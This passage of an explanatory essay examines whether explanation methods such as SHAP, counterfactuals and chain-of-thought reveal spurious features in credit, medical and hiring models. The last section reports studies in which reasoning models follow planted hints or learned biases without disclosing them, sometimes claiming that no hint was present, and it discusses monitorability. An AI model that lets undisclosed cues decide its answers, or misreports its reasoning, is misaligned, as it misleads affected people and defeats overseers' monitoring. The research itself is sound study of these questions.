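| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | No |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Yes |
| C | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | Yes |
| D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | No |

A high attribution doesn't distinguish A from B, and an attribution of zero doesn't distinguish C from D.

The theorem generalises this to any rule that a developer might use to decide, from the attribution, whether a model responds to a feature. Call the rule's *sensitivity* the lowest probability with which it detects a model that responds, and its *specificity* the lowest probability with which it clears a model that doesn't. Then

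specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If a rule detects every responsive model at least 90% of the time, there is at least one unresponsive model that it clears at most 10% of the time. A developer could do as well by ignoring the attribution and flagging models as responsive at random 90% of the time.

The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around the value in question and the baseline includes values beyond the range of small changes that the developer is asking about. The second is that the set of possible models includes functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption. Linear models do not, and most attribution methods give the right answer for them.

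This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied less adverse settings. For one very simple family of curves with randomly drawn coefficients, they prove that the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction for the curve more than a quarter of the time.

They then trained ordinary networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution had indicated how much the output would change. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

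The image results are limited evidence about hospital tags because each "feature" was a single pixel. A tag covers many pixels, and adding or removing it is a much larger change than changing one pixel by 10%. In the planted-tag experiments, SHAP located the tag very well.

Günther and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by another route. They call an explanation *informative* if it makes the set of models that could have produced it less complex than the set that merely gives the same prediction. They measure the complexity of a set of functions F by how well its members can fit random labels:

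R(F) = average of [ the largest value of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) for any f in F ]

Each label σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the average is over these labels and random choices of the n points xᵢ. An explanation that only repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful but uninformative, because it rules nothing out.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
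|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A function whose gradient is limited in size and changes slowly |
| SHAP, interventional | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual found by a local search | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual that is certainly the closest one | (Always informative) | Any of these |

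The result for SHAP is the most surprising, since SHAP averages over much of the data instead of using only the region near one input. The proof relies on the fact that a deep tree can have arbitrarily narrow branches. Such a tree can fit any random labels at the n points and still give the required SHAP values at the input being explained. A counterfactual guaranteed to be the closest avoids the problem because it shows that no smaller change alters the decision, but Günther and colleagues note that practical software doesn't provide that guarantee.

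"Not informative" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. In an additive model like Caruana's, SHAP recovers exactly how far each feature moved a patient's score from the average. But Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP isn't informative if each feature's curve can be a tree of any depth, because the curve's value at one point doesn't limit its values elsewhere. A developer could still learn from the SHAP values that the tag had determined one patient's diagnosis, but could not infer from them how the model treats the next patient.

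Günther and colleagues say that collecting more explanations doesn't help if each one is uninformative. For simpler sets of models, they expect that enough explanations would show whether a model uses a spurious feature, but they leave open how many are needed.

### Simple models and narrow questions

Defenders of attribution can reply that trained models are rarely as awkward as the ones in the proofs. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that local methods did better on tabular data for this reason, since networks may learn fairly simple functions there. The planted-feature experiments also partly support this reply, since several methods found tags and words far more often than chance.

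It is hard to know whether a particular model is simple enough. Günther and colleagues point out that researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature, meaning that their gradients change slowly, but that low-curvature functions are still a complex set. Their theory doesn't yet establish how smooth a model must be for its explanations to be useful in practice. They propose that developers supply additional information with the explanation, such as a guarantee that the gradient changes only slowly within a stated distance of the person's data. If the size of the gradient is also limited, that guarantee is enough to make a gradient explanation informative.

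A second reply is to choose an attribution that matches the question. In the table of four models, the attribution equals the effect of removing the tag completely, though it doesn't show the effect of fading the tag slightly. The theorem doesn't cover complete removal, because it requires a baseline outside the range of changes under study. A baseline without a tag may therefore suit a developer who only wants to know whether the tag's presence matters. In general, the attribution equals the effect of removal only when the tag's effect doesn't depend on other features. Otherwise, the method has to divide a joint effect between the tag and those features.

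Developers can also avoid attributions and run the model repeatedly, which is a form of intervention test. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works if there is a known limit, L, on how fast the output can change. The developer tries n random values of the feature within a range δ and raises the alarm if the output ever moves by more than a threshold. In their simplest case, this never produces a false alarm, and it detects a change of size ε with probability at least

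1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, five runs are enough for a 92% chance of detection. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten pixels of a watermark would need roughly 20,000 for a chance above 90%. Most of these runs are needed because every combination of small changes to the pixels has to be considered. A developer needs only two runs to find out whether erasing the whole watermark changes one patient's diagnosis.

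## Would a legally sufficient explanation reveal a spurious feature?

People turned down for a loan usually can't run the model, as a developer can, so what they learn depends on the explanation they get. A common form of explanation can be true, clear and useful and still leave out a spurious feature that would have changed the result.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this form, the counterfactual explanation, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018). Their method starts from a person's data x and searches for altered data x′ that minimise

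λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data, y′ is the output the person wanted, and d measures how much the data have changed. The first term favours the desired output and the second favours small changes. The computer raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. To compare changes in different features, such as income and age, the method divides each change by how much that feature typically varies:

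d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median distance between its values and their own median.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell thought counterfactuals suited data protection law because they could help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one in future. People can understand a counterfactual without knowing about machine learning, and a company can supply one without publishing its formula, which reduces the conflict with trade secrets. The CJEU suggested a similar kind of explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

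### Two true explanations for one refusal

Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant 0.02 points for every thousand euros of income, plus 0.5 points for having a type A phone. It grants the loan if the score is at least 1.2. In the training data, people with that phone repaid more often because a large employer gave it to its permanent staff. The employer has since stopped, so the phone is now a spurious feature.

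An applicant who earns 50,000 and has a phone other than phone A scores 1.0. The lender truthfully tells her that she would have been approved with an income of 60,000. But she would also have been approved with phone A, which would have raised her score to 1.5. Phone A adds as much to the score as 25,000 of income, so an applicant who has it needs to earn only 35,000.

The method's explanation depends on how the developer measures a change of phone. If the median absolute deviation of income is 10,000, raising the applicant's income from 50,000 to 60,000 counts as a distance of 1. If fewer than half of applicants have phone A, the phone's median absolute deviation is zero, so the formula would divide by zero and the developer has to choose a scale. The nearest counterfactual changes her phone if the developer counts that change as 0.5, but changes her income if the developer counts it as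 2.

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) argue that an explanation that highlights some features and withholds others gives the decision-maker a good deal of power. Someone has to decide how to compare different features and which changes a person could realistically make. A change in the data also may not match any single action. For example, an applicant who moves to a better-paid job also shortens her time with her current employer, which a model might count against her.

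The lender may have an innocent reason to mention only the income. Telling applicants about the phone would encourage them to buy one to raise their scores, even though owning one wouldn't make them any more likely to repay.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell acknowledged part of this problem. A counterfactual that changes a person's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. They recommended offering several varied counterfactuals. Two would be enough here, but a model with many features could have a great many counterfactuals.

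It is unclear whether the statement about income would satisfy the CJEU by itself, because the explanation must also let the applicant understand which of her data the company used. A list that included "phone type" would at least give her something to ask about. The same duty would help less with the tag model, because "chest X-ray" would accurately describe the data it used.

### An error somewhere nearby

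From the statement about income, the applicant can learn how to get a different decision, but not whether the original decision was wrong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) call help with getting a different decision *recourse*. They distinguish it from contestability, which they argue standard explanations do little to support.

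They consider two ways a refusal can be wrong. The applicant might be someone who would have repaid, or her true data might imply a probability of repayment above the lender's threshold, so that the lender's own policy required it to approve her. Either would be a strong reason to reverse the decision. The model's mistake about some other, similar set of data is a much weaker reason.

An explanation can reveal a mistake by contradicting a sensible rule of thumb, such as that nearly identical applicants should get the same answer, or that asking for a larger loan shouldn't improve an applicant's chances. Freiesleben and colleagues found a case that broke both rules in a public dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants. Their model refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. LIME also gave the requested amount a positive weight.

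Something is wrong with this model, but its mistake may be the acceptance at 1,382 rather than the refusal. An adaptation of one of their counterexamples shows how this can happen. In it, the lender requires a probability of repayment above 50%, and the two applicants have nearly identical data.

| | True probability of repayment | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
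| Applicant | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Nearest counterfactual | 26% | 52% | Accept | Refuse |

The counterfactual reveals a real error, but correcting that error would not help the applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for LIME and for Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which the model almost always gives the same decision.

The argument is sound, but its standard is high, because the explanation must be enough to overturn a decision. An odd explanation could still justify human review of the case. How much weight such an explanation deserves depends on the model. The model behind the odd loan result was right about 68% of test applicants, while accepting everyone would have been right for 70%. Freiesleben and colleagues had deliberately let it overfit, so errors close to any given applicant were to be expected.

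Their proofs don't cover the rule of thumb most relevant to spurious features, that only causally relevant features should affect a decision. They expect their conclusion to hold for it too, and the phone example supports this. If the lender deleted the phone's 0.5 points, the applicant would still score 1.0 and still be refused. The only direct effect would be that people with phone A who earn between 35,000 and 60,000 would lose their loans. The applicant would benefit only if the lender also retrained the model or lowered the threshold.

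She might have a legal objection that doesn't depend on whether she would have repaid. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, quotes a provision of the Consumer Credit Directive that requires lenders to assess relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. A type of phone hardly qualifies as such information, but she can raise this objection only if she knows that the decision relied on it.

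### Conflicting models, wrong data and neglected facts

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that they think are strong enough to reverse a decision. The first is disagreement between equally good models. A lender could train 100 models by the same procedure, varying only choices such as the random starting point, and report how many would have refused the applicant. If 60 would refuse and 40 would accept, at least 40 of them must be wrong about her, whichever answer is right. In general,

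probability that a randomly chosen model is wrong ≥ the smaller of the two shares

This shows that the outcome depended partly on chance, which is a good reason for a human to review the case. It doesn't show a 40% probability that her refusal was wrong, because if refusal is the right answer, the 40 models that would have accepted her are wrong. The test could also miss the phone, because all 100 models learn from the same data and could all rely on the phone. The applicant would then have no disagreement between models to point to.

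The second kind is incorrect data. If the lender recorded an income of 50,000 but the applicant can prove that she earns 60,000, she should get the loan under the model's own rule. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend telling people which data the lender used and giving them *what-if access*, which lets them try a limited number of other inputs and see the model's output.

What-if access could reveal that the score depends on phone type. The applicant would see phone type among her data, change it, and watch her score rise from 1.0 to 1.5. One more trial, with a different income, would let her work out the formula, if she knew that it added the two features. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that such access may expose proprietary information. A more complicated model would be harder to reconstruct, but the applicant would also have more features to try.

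Correcting data can also leave a spurious feature in place. Suppose the applicant does have phone A, but the lender recorded it wrongly. She corrects the record and gets the loan, but the model still uses phone type to decide who gets one. The proof that wrong data justify a reversal assumes that the model is right, and a spurious feature undermines that assumption.

The third kind is evidence that was not among the model's inputs. A student flagged by cheating-detection software might produce earlier drafts of an essay, and a loan applicant years of rent receipts. There may be no known way to adjust the model's estimate for such evidence, so the student or applicant has to persuade a person that it matters.

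Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that, with ideal models, using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. This is guaranteed only if the lender's threshold is 50%. Suppose 92% of applicants would repay and the lender requires a probability above 90%. With no further evidence, it lends to everyone and is wrong about 8% of them. New evidence then splits the applicants into two equal groups, with repayment rates of 99% and 85%. The lender refuses the second group, most of whom would have repaid, and is now wrong about 43% of all applicants. Applicants as a group are worse off, though the lender may be better off, since a 90% threshold makes sense if a default costs nine times as much as turning away a good customer.

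Rent receipts could still help an individual applicant. They might even win her the loan without anyone discovering that the model used her phone.

According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the GDPR arguably already entitles people to all three kinds of evidence. The right to express a point of view would cover additional facts, and the right to an explanation could extend to what-if access. Courts have yet to confirm this interpretation, and Freiesleben and colleagues accept that lenders would find some of these entitlements burdensome.

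### When the lender chooses the explanation

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), by Bordt, Finck and colleagues, examines situations where the party giving an explanation and the party receiving it have opposed interests. Since explanation methods often disagree and there is often no agreed way to tell which is correct, a company can choose the explanation that suits it. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post hoc explanations are unsuited to achieving the law's aims in such situations, and that other mechanisms may achieve them better.

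The lender in the phone example would not need to lie or tamper with its software. Suppose applicants earn 55,000 on average and 40% of them have phone A. SHAP, in its interventional version, gives these attributions for the applicant who scored 1.0:

- income: 0.02 × (50 − 55) = −0.10
- phone: 0.5 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.20

The attributions show that the phone counted against her twice as much as her income did, but the counterfactual included only her income. A lender that wanted to hide the phone's role could therefore choose to give counterfactuals. Under American rules, a lender that compared her with the average of all applicants would get the same ranking as SHAP and would have to list the phone among its principal reasons. Whether a legally sufficient explanation reveals the feature can depend on which form of explanation the law accepts.

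Bauer, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Institutionalizing explainability in credit scoring*, see this as a gap in current regulation. The rules don't specify what counts as a sufficient explanation, how anyone can verify that it is faithful, or how to stop companies from framing it to their own advantage. They propose a regulated intermediary that would translate a model's behaviour into standard disclosures, with separate versions for consumers and supervisors. A standard format would stop the lender from choosing a different method for each awkward case, but it would reveal the phone only if it required the disclosure to list every influential feature.

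Even legal experts can find the available explanations unhelpful. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) used an imagined credit application to show experts in law and AI several kinds of explanation. The experts found them hard to understand and lacking in information. State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts' views on whether an explanation complied were closely tied to whether it helped people exercise their rights. The study was small, with nine questionnaires and six interviews, but its participants were far better placed to use an explanation than most loan applicants.

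### Rating the methods and justifying the decision

To assess which explanation methods fit the law best, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether an explanation omits features that matter. They then weighted the properties by how strongly they judged each article of the AI Act to require them. The table shows scores calculated from their ratings for four of the methods under Article 86, which covers explanations to affected people. The best possible score in the table is 1. DiCE produces several varied counterfactuals.

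| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The ratings fit the phone example quite well. DiCE scored 5 out of 5 for including only features that matter, but 3 out of 5 for including all of them. The statement about income likewise mentions only a feature that matters but leaves out others.

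The precise numbers deserve little weight. ChatGPT proposed the first ratings. Sovrano and colleagues changed every one of them after consulting the literature, but they did not test the methods on actual decisions. SHAP's perfect score for faithfulness is also hard to reconcile with the proofs that its values may reveal little about how a model behaves. Sovrano and colleagues say that the scores do not prove compliance and should only help developers choose promising methods.

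Górski doubts that a better explanation method would be enough. He argues that technical explanations often create a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally complies with a transparency rule but consumers learn nothing they can use. He wants the right to explanation to include both a technical account of how the system reached its decision and a justification of that decision based on legal, procedural and social norms.

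This would help the applicant if the lender had to justify every feature that affected her score, since it would struggle to defend scoring her on her phone. But if the lender had to justify only the refusal, it could say that 50,000 is too little for a loan of this size. That might be a respectable reason even though applicants with phone A get the same loan on 35,000. The applicant therefore needs both a justification and a faithful account of what the model used, which Górski's broad reading of the right would give her.

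The wider literature may offer companies little guidance. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber (2026) found that most academic work meant to connect law and explanation methods fails to do so.

### What a regulator could see

Defenders of explanation rights can reply that an explanation can be useful without exposing a faulty model. For example, someone refused a loan who learns that the lender recorded the wrong income can get it corrected, even if no spurious feature contributed to the refusal. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, treats explanations as necessary for contesting a decision but not sufficient without safeguards such as genuine human oversight.

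Explanations may also reveal more to someone who can compare many of them. Suppose the lender counts a change of phone as a distance of 3. Its counterfactuals will never mention the phone, because getting a loan by changing income always takes a smaller distance. But the lender will tell refused applicants with phone A that they needed an income of 35,000, and all other refused applicants that they needed 60,000. No single applicant would notice anything odd. A regulator or court with a few dozen of these explanations would see two different thresholds and could ask what separated the two groups.

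Regulators can also demand a general account of the model. Mike describes a fine that the Swedish data protection authority imposed on Klarna Bank in March 2022. Klarna's privacy notice listed the types of data it used in automated credit decisions, but not which combinations of circumstances would always lead to a refusal. The authority held that Klarna had to disclose both. Under that standard, the lender in the example would have to say that it refuses everyone who earns less than 35,000 and everyone without phone A who earns less than 60,000, so an accurate explanation would have to mention the phone.

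This would establish that the model uses the phone, but a regulator would still need repayment records to find out whether the phone predicts repayment. Those records are incomplete for incomes between 35,000 and 60,000, the range where the phone matters, because the lender refuses everyone in that range without phone A. The regulator could compare applicants with and without phone A above 60,000, where both get loans, but the result might not hold for people who earn less. To get direct evidence about those people, the regulator would need the lender to approve some of the applicants its model rejects.

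## Do language models name the cue that decided their answer?

Language models now screen job applicants, grade work and answer medical questions. A lender that used one could copy its written reasons into refusal letters, and most readers would find those reasons more satisfying than a list of SHAP values.

A language model's stated reasons can influence its answer only if it writes them first, because it generates text piece by piece and each piece depends on what came before it. Even then, anything else in the prompt, such as a name or the order of the options, can also influence the answer.

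*Reasoning models* are language models trained to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes this training as effectively a search for the reasoning that most helps the model reach a highly rated answer. Reasoning can help without mentioning everything that affected the answer.

### Two candidates in two orders

Suppose an employer asks a model which of two candidates to interview. Maya has seven years' experience and no degree, and Tom has three years' experience and a degree. The employer runs the comparison twice, changing only the order of the candidates.

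| Option A | Option B | Model's choice | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Tom | Maya | Seven years' experience outweighs the missing degree |
| Tom | Maya | Tom | A degree gives a stronger foundation than experience alone |

Both reasons are sensible and fit the candidates' CVs, so someone who saw only one of them would have no cause for suspicion. Only the second run shows that the model chose whoever came first.

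Suppose the employer does the same with 100 pairs of candidates. The model picks the same person both times in 70 pairs, whoever is listed first in 26, and whoever is listed second in 4. Some of these changes are due to chance, because models can give different answers to the same prompt. Chance should produce the two kinds of change about equally often, so it would explain about 4 of the 26 pairs, which suggests that order decided the other 22. If the reasoning mentions the order in 2 of the 26 pairs, the disclosure rate is about 8%.

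Researchers use the same procedure, with a cue that they add to the prompt:

1. Ask the question without the cue and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the answer the cue points to.
4. Count how many of those cases mention the cue in the reasoning.

### Hints in exam questions

Turpin and colleagues (2023) were the first to show that modern language models can fail to mention the cue that changed their answer. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added cues such as an authority figure's opinion or a pattern in the position of the answers in worked examples. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the explanations never mentioned them.

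Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint in multiple-choice exam questions. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Further training that rewarded models for their final answers improved disclosure modestly, then the gains levelled off. When training made a model exploit the hints more often, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Because this kind of training rewards the answer, mentioning the hint earns no reward. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which a model's reasoning stated that the question contained no hints.

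Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of the six kinds of hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, excluding those where the hint was the answer's position. The table shows how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint in those cases, as judged by another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.

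| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A tag in the prompt contains an answer key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |
| The options are reordered so that this answer comes first | Not scored |

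The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and bigger models weren't consistently better.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment, nearly double the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the online version of the model may have changed. The choice of judge affected the overall rate, which was 82.6% instead of 69.7% when Young used keyword searches and a panel of three other language models on the same 10,276 cases. Comparing rates from different studies therefore can't establish whether disclosure is improving.

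Young also ran each prompt only once, so some of the switches may have happened by chance. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, describe a more careful procedure that they use at OpenAI. They run each question 30 times with the cue and 30 times without it. They use 60% of the runs to decide whether the cue had a real effect, and only the rest to measure how well the reasoning reveals it. Using this procedure, they found that the cue in one earlier test had too little effect late in training for the results to be reliable. Those results had seemed to show the reasoning becoming less revealing as training progressed.

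### The reasoning and the final answer

People affected by a decision are likely to see only the model's final answer, which reveals much less than the reasoning before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models. The model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of these cases, only in its answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%, which leaves about 32% in which it did so in both. Someone who read both the reasoning and the answer would therefore find an acknowledgment of the hint in about 88% of cases, compared with about 33% for someone who saw only the answer.

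Young found a similar gap and suggests that models recognise the hint internally but systematically suppress it in their answers. The figures don't establish this, because final answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning. A model that has learned to summarise the case for its chosen option would leave out the hint just as it leaves out most other details.

### Cues that nobody planted

A planted hint is a sentence in the prompt that points directly to an answer, so the model can easily repeat it. But a spurious preference for the first option, learned in training, doesn't correspond to any sentence. The reordering hint is the closest of the six to the employer's problem, but Young's keyword search could not detect it because it added no text to search for.

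Spurious features also usually predict the right answer in the training data, whereas Young's hints were always wrong. This difference may matter a great deal, since DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones in an experiment by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences that models had picked up in training. They tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. Their method resembles UNMASK, but it also checks the models' stated reasons.

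1. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests features that might affect the decision.
2. It writes two versions of many applications, one that makes the feature more prominent and one that removes or reverses it.
3. The model under test decides on both versions.
4. The program keeps a feature if the decisions change significantly more often in one direction than in the other, and if the reasoning cites the feature in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

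The effects were mostly between two and six percentage points. The table gives some examples.

| Task | Model | Favoured applicants | Difference in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Claude Sonnet 4 | Women | 5.1 points |
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Spanish speakers | 4.0 points |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | People with better English | 4.8 points |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | People who write formally | 4.4 points |
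| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Members of minority religions | 3.7 points |

Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one because of the applicant's debt-to-income ratio. It approved the other, arguing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Each explanation looks reasonable on its own, and the inconsistency is visible only when the two are compared.

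Arcuschin and colleagues tested the method by instructing a model to favour certain applicants. The method found 34 of 40 preferences the model was instructed to hide, and correctly excluded all 40 it was instructed to state openly.

Like UNMASK, the method misses any feature that the language model doesn't suggest, and its edits may change more than the intended feature. Arcuschin and colleagues leave users to decide whether a feature is a legitimate basis for a decision. For example, formal writing might predict repayment, but they had no repayment records to test this. The results show that models leave influential features out of their reasoning, but they don't show that all these features are spurious.

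A model can mention a feature without honestly disclosing its influence. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' demographics far more often than the other models did, but in loan decisions it called them irrelevant. The method counts such a denial as a mention, so it would exclude the feature even if the denial were false.

### The case for reading the reasoning anyway

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that cue tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. Any short account of a large calculation must omit things, but it may still be accurate. In cases where the reasoning had omitted the hint, they replaced all of the reasoning with three dots. In many experiments, this changed the answer more than 20% of the time, so the reasoning had affected the answer. The hint may have led the model to build a case for the hinted answer,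 which then led it to give that answer.

This is a fair defence of the reasoning as part of the calculation. It is less helpful for finding a spurious feature, because an accurate account that omits the order of the candidates hides the fault as effectively as a false one.

Zaman and Srivastava also ran the same prompts many times and calculated the chance that at least one of k answers that followed the hint would mention it:

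1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of answers that followed the hint, c is how many of them mentioned it, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 10 of 100 answers mention the hint, a random sample of 16 has an 84% chance of including at least one mention. For the hint about a professor's opinion, one small model reached nearly 90% with 16 answers, and two others stayed below 50%. For hints given as metadata or black squares beside the answer, more answers made little difference.

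Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as evidence that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But the example shows the measure can be high even when 90% of the answers omit the hint. It is a better guide to whether a developer could discover a cue than to whether an applicant's own explanation is complete.

Occasional disclosure can be enough for a developer to find a spurious cue. Suppose the employer's model mentions the order of the candidates in 8% of the decisions that depend on it. If these mentions are independent, there is about a 98% chance that at least one appears in the reasoning for 50 such decisions. The employer could use another language model to search for these mentions, then swap the order of the candidates to confirm the fault. This works only if the disclosure rate is above zero, and it can't help a rejected candidate who receives a single letter.

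Written reasoning also tends to be more informative when a model can't do the task without it. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, measured whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the same answer. Several leading models did well on difficult problems. A model has to write down the intermediate steps of a long mathematical problem, but it needs none to prefer the first candidate. The explanation for choosing Maya might score well on this measure, since a reader could follow it to the same choice without knowing about the order.

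### Is disclosure improving?

Whether language models name the cue that decided their answer depends on the measure. In Young's experiment, the newer model from each of two families acknowledged hints more often: 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale against 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and 68.3% for Qwen3.5-27B against 56.3% for QwQ-32B. These comparisons used the same questions and judge. However, Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with a similar model not trained to reason, and found that both had the same number of undisclosed preferences in loan decisions.

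Guan and colleagues at OpenAI measure *monitorability*, which is how well one model, the monitor, can infer what another model did. The score combines how often the monitor detects a behaviour when it is present with how often it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. They prefer this measure to faithfulness because reasoning can be useful without being complete. For example, a monitor can follow a multiplication that omits the step 2 × 2 = 4.

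In December 2025, OpenAI reported that most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable, especially when they reasoned for longer. Monitorability didn't fall much during two large training runs, but it was very low on a test of whether reasoning reveals that a model is trying to please the user.

The next year's results were worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, released in September, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

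| What the monitor can see | Astra's monitorability compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning |
| Reasoning, actions and final answers | Generally lower |
| Actions and final answers only | Higher |

Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter reasoning, and sometimes almost none. The gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of reasoning from both models. The improvement in the last row is smaller than it looks, because in some tests the apparent gain came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol. In two tests, though, OpenAI found that Astra's final answers cited the added cue more often.

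One of these tests used health questions with a cue that, judging by the test's name, was the patient's opinion. The cue changed the pattern of Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning, even when long, gave seemingly independent grounds for them. Astra's final answers cited the cue as a reason more often than Sol's did. A patient reading Astra's answer would therefore be more likely to learn about the cue than a developer who monitored only the reasoning.

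Anthropic reports that the written reasoning of its model Claude Opus 4.8 is "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". Reasoning can match behavior without naming every cue that influenced it. For example, when the employer's model writes reasoning that favors Maya and then picks her, its reasoning also matches its behavior.
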